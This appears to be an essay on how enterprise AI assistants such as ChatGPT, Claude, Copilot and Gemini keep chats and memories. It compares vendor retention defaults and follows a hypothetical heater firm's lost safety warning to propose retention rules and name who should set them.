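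| Assistant | How long chats stay | Memory | Who can change this | Temporary chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Indefinitely | On in most accounts | The owner can set a limit of 90 days or more. Admins control memory by role, and users can turn off their own | OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days |
| Claude Enterprise | Indefinitely | Off | The owner can set a limit of 30 days or more and can turn memory on. Users can then turn off their own | They stay for at least 30 days, and owners can export them |
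| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Depends on the firm's retention policy | On | Admins, and users for their own memory | The firm can search them like any other chat |
| Gemini app | 18 months | — | Only admins, who can choose 3, 18 or 36 months or turn history off | — |
| Gemini inside Gmail and other Workspace apps | Indefinitely | — | Admins, who can set a limit of 90 days or more or let users choose | — |

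The vendors disagree about the right default, and Google has two. The Gemini app keeps a question for 18 months, while Gemini's panel in Gmail keeps the same question until somebody deletes it. When it announced saved history for the panel, Google (2026) said that Vault, its tool for retention and legal holds, did not yet cover that history.

Doing nothing can also cause deletion. In May 2025 Google (2025) told administrators that it would set the Gemini app to delete history older than 18 months unless they chose otherwise. A firm in a lawsuit could have lost evidence by ignoring that notice.

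OpenAI's rebuilt memory system, which it calls improved memory, is off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare and in Enterprise accounts with what it calls a Regulated Workspace. American health privacy law requires hospitals to sign a contract with any company that handles patient data for them, and OpenAI's version of that contract doesn't cover improved memory. Staff must not enter patient information when using the feature, and OpenAI tells administrators who turn it on to warn them. Anthropic doesn't offer memory to customers with health privacy or public-sector agreements.

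This leaves out ordinary firms, whose staff mention illnesses too. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* examined 179,057 ChatGPT conversations from 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found personal health information in 21% of the conversations. The rate at an office would surely be much lower, because many people in those countries use ChatGPT as an informal doctor. Even at 2%, though, the heater firm would accumulate about 100,000 such chats a year.

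### What "memory on" decides

An administrator who turns memory on makes several decisions with one switch, and a good retention schedule would treat them separately.

Keeping a chat and extracting facts from it are separate decisions. In a study by Dash and colleagues, only 25 of 80 people had ever asked ChatGPT to remember something. Extraction can also change what the facts mean. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* found that ChatGPT turned passing symptoms into lasting diagnoses.

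Vendors set different limits on what their assistants save to memory. By default Claude doesn't save health, religion, politics or similar subjects, and it won't save someone's criminal history or immigration status even on request. Microsoft says that a firm's administrators can't restrict what enters Copilot's memory. According to a Microsoft notice reposted by the IT company itelio, *(Updated) Enhanced Personalization via Communication Memory in Copilot*, Copilot also builds memories from emails, chats and meeting transcripts by default, so a remark can enter its memory even if nobody typed it to an assistant.

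Each layer also has its own lifespan. Microsoft says that if a Copilot user deletes every chat that mentioned a fact, Copilot drops what it inferred from those chats within seven days but keeps any saved memory. Claude's memories now outlast the chats they came from. In the older version, which some Enterprise customers may still have, deleting a chat also removed its information from the summary. Anthropic also says that memory follows the firm's chat retention policy, which is hard to reconcile with memories that survive an expired chat. A firm should test what happens before relying on either statement.

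People can easily misjudge who can read these layers. A Claude owner can't open an employee's memory page but can request data exports that include every memory. According to OpenAI, when someone accepts an invitation to a ChatGPT Business workspace and chooses to merge their personal account, their private chats and memories move permanently into the employer's workspace.

Under a 90-day retention limit in Claude Enterprise, opening a chat restarts the 90 days. Chats in a project, a shared folder for related work, follow the project's retention period instead, which is indefinite unless the owner sets one. If the heater firm used Claude and the engineer kept the heater chats in a project, the firm's 90-day limit would not apply to the thermostat warning. Turning memory off can instead delete too much. If an owner does this in Claude, it immediately and permanently deletes every employee's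 memories. In ChatGPT Business, it deletes their saved memories. An administrator trying to be careful after a lawyer's letter could therefore destroy evidence.

Staff may learn little about any of this. A firm can search temporary chats in Copilot and export them from Claude, though employees could reasonably think these chats are private. Some products include ways to inform staff. ChatGPT Enterprise lets a firm show them its AI policy every 30 days, and Claude notifies users who have allowed it to save information on sensitive subjects each time it does so.

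### Four defaults at the heater firm

The table compares four defaults after five years, at five million chats a year from the heater firm's staff. It also shows whether the engineer's warning of March 10, 2026 still exists when the burned customer's lawyer writes on August 17. Current products don't reliably delete memories along with their chats, but the table assumes that the assistant does so unless the default sets a different rule.

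| Default | Chats held after five years | The warning on August 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every chat until somebody deletes it | 25 million | There in full |
| Remember only what users ask for, and delete chats after 30 days | About 0.4 million | Gone since April 9 |
| Keep every chat for 90 days | About 1.2 million | Gone since June 8 |
| File chats that belong in the retention schedule, and delete the rest after 90 days | About 1.7 million, if 2% belong in the schedule | There if somebody filed it |

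Keeping every chat until somebody deletes it suits people who want an assistant that remembers everything. It also appeals to people who want evidence kept, although few of them ask for this much. The best argument for it is that the firm can always delete a chat later but can't recover one it has destroyed. But people rarely delete chats, so in practice the firm would keep them forever. By 2031 it would hold 25 million, including those of everyone who had left, and a thief or an opposing lawyer might get any of them. In Europe, the firm would also need a reason to keep the personal data in them. The warning would survive, but the customer's lawyers would probably read it before anyone at the firm did.

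Saving memories only on request comes closest to what people who favor forgetting want. The user controls what stays, and a manager's assistant would not save a colleague's depression just because it came up in a message about cover. But people seldom ask assistants to remember things. At the rates Dash and colleagues found, the heater firm's staff would have about 51,000 saved memories, of which they had requested 2,100, and nearly 1,400 people would have requested none. They might ask more often if the assistant stopped saving things itself. Even so, it would not save important details that users overlook, as the engineer might while thinking about a test plan.

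An expiry date satisfies records managers, who like rules that apply to everyone and don't depend on what a document says. Microsoft Teams already works this way at many firms. It deletes meeting recordings and transcripts after 120 days unless an administrator picks another period, from one day to 99,999. Microsoft chose 120 days because, on average, more than 99% of recordings are never watched again after that, according to Petri's *M365 Changelog*. Microsoft explains that anyone who can edit a recording can extend or remove its expiry date. Some institutions change the default. Oklahoma State University keeps recordings for five years and emails the owner when one expires, according to its *Microsoft Teams* (2026).

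The 99% figure is a good reason to think staff won't miss old recordings, but an injured customer could still need one that nobody at the firm watches again. A 90-day limit would have deleted the warning 70 days before the lawyer's letter. The firm's actual limit of 180 days would have left it 20 days to act, but that was luck, and a burn the following winter would have come after the warning was deleted. Any limit short enough to reduce the store much would be too short to cover injuries from a product that people use for ten years.

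Several lawyers recommend some version of sorting chats by the retention schedule because it deals with importance directly. Reed Smith, a law firm, advises companies to save final work in a proper records system, keep drafts and other passing AI output only briefly, and not treat the AI tool itself as the place to keep records. Today's General Counsel's *Chats, Recordings, and AI Prompts Are Reshaping Records Retention* (2026) relays similar advice for all kinds of chats and recordings. Records managers would be happy with this default, and so would most people who want evidence kept, provided the firm doesn't choose the classes to suit itself.

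Sorting the chats is the hard part. If staff spent 20 seconds on each chat, five million chats would take about 28,000 hours a year, the working time of 14 people. Software could do it instead, but it would make errors. Suppose 500 chats a year raise a real safety concern, and the software also flags 1% of the others by mistake. Each employee would see a false alarm only about once every two weeks, but there would be 100 false alarms for every real one, and people would learn to dismiss them. Xu and colleagues' filter for sensitive subjects mislabeled chats fairly often, which suggests that 1% is optimistic for a small model.

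The usual test for a record would also miss the engineer's warning, because nobody acted on it. Reed Smith suggests asking whether anyone relied on the AI's output to make a decision or put it into a finished document. The National Archives' test would miss the warning too. But the customer is complaining that the firm ignored the danger. A manufacturer's retention schedule therefore needs a class for safety concerns that applies as soon as somebody raises one, whether or not anyone responds.

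With such a class, the warning should have become a record on the day the engineer typed it. The assistant could have answered the question about the test plan and offered to log the concern in the heater's safety file. The engineer would have checked the wording, changed "overheats" back to "may overheat", and sent it. The person signing off the product would have seen the warning before the heater went on sale, and the firm would have kept the record until 15 years after the last heater was sold. The chat could have expired in June with little loss.

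The prompt also does less harm to candor than letting managers read chats, because the engineer decides what goes in the file. But the engineer might decline, especially if the product is late and the boss is impatient, and research on defaults suggests that many people would close the prompt. The firm could keep any chat that triggered a prompt for two years, even if the employee dismissed the prompt, and let only compliance staff open the chat. Some employees would then avoid the words that trigger prompts. But the firm would still have had the engineer's chat more than a year after the lawsuit began.

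The best default for the heater firm is this one, with a longer period for everything else. Keeping ordinary chats for six months would let staff pick up most unfinished work. It also fits the periods that people suggested in Alashwali and Cranor's study, though there is little evidence for any exact number. After five years, the firm would hold about three million chats instead of 25 million.

### What the four views could accept

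People who hold the four views could probably agree on these rules, even if some of them would want more:

1. A memory goes when the chat it came from goes, unless the user chose to save it.
2. Safety concerns, decisions and anything sent to outsiders move out of the assistant into the firm's ordinary records.
3. A single legal hold covers chats, temporary chats, memories and their earlier versions, and blocks any setting that would wipe them.
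4. The assistant doesn't save facts about a colleague's health or private life on its own initiative.
5. Anyone typing to the assistant can see how long the chat will last and who can open it.

People who want an assistant that remembers everything would lose the most under the first and fourth rules. They would still get continuity, because users could save their preferences and projects, and firms could set a long retention period for chats. Vendors would need to change their products, since several break the first rule today and deletion often misses copies.

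People disagree about how long to keep an ordinary chat that contains no record. Six months will seem absurdly short to anyone who wants an assistant to know their whole working life, while a privacy lawyer may ask why the firm needs more than one month. There is also disagreement about whether to keep a chat after an employee dismisses a prompt to save it. Someone representing customers burned by a product would want the chat kept, while someone worried about staff feeling free to think aloud would say the employee had already answered. The customers have the better case where a product can injure people, but if the chat was about a weak sales idea, the firm should let it be deleted. A third dispute is whether an employer may keep a memory that an employee has deleted, as Microsoft's new retention setting allows. Outside a legal hold, it is hard to see why the firm would need to.

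### Who should decide

Employees should control what their own assistant remembers about them, such as a preference for short reports, because these details matter little to anyone else. But they shouldn't decide alone whether to keep evidence. Google left that decision to 360 employees, and a judge held the company responsible for the evidence that was lost.

The employer should set the period for ordinary chats, decide who can open them, and issue legal holds. Ramsden and Loring (2026), in *Ephemerality and Managing Records in the Age of AI*, advise companies to name who sets retention, who can suspend deletion, who responds to holds and who can retrieve information from vendors. At the heater firm, these might be the records manager, the head lawyer and someone in IT, each with a deputy because the 20 days after the August letter fall in the holiday season. Ramsden and Loring also recommend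 testing that a company can preserve the relevant material without halting deletion of everything else. They say that letting chats disappear can be the right result, as long as the company has chosen it deliberately.

An employer shouldn't decide alone how long to keep warnings about its own products. British American Tobacco had a written policy and good lawyers, and its files still disappeared. The law already sets minimum periods for keeping brokers' messages, and it could do the same for safety concerns that manufacturers' employees raise on paper, in email or in chat. Countries with no limit on how long firms can keep personal data would also have to set one, since a firm that worries only about lawsuits has little reason to delete a note about somebody's depression.

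Vendors have too much say over what assistants keep, because most customers leave the default settings alone. Vendors also benefit from longer memories, which make users reluctant to switch. Some already ask before collecting the most sensitive material. Collab365's *OpenAI gives Enterprise admins control over ChatGPT screen context capture* reports that ChatGPT's Computer History, which records what people do in the apps they choose, stays off until an administrator enables it and the employee opts in. Requiring both to agree would also suit memory drawn from emails and meetings, though far fewer people would then use it.

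For ordinary chats, a simpler fix would be to ask the firm's administrator once how long to keep them. *Who sets the consent signal?* describes how Cloudflare, which runs infrastructure for websites, asks the owner of each new site about AI training during setup, so that the site's signal reflects an explicit decision. An assistant could likewise stay off until the administrator had picked a retention period, with no option preselected. Some administrators would pick one at random to get past the screen, but the firm could at least find out who had chosen it and when.
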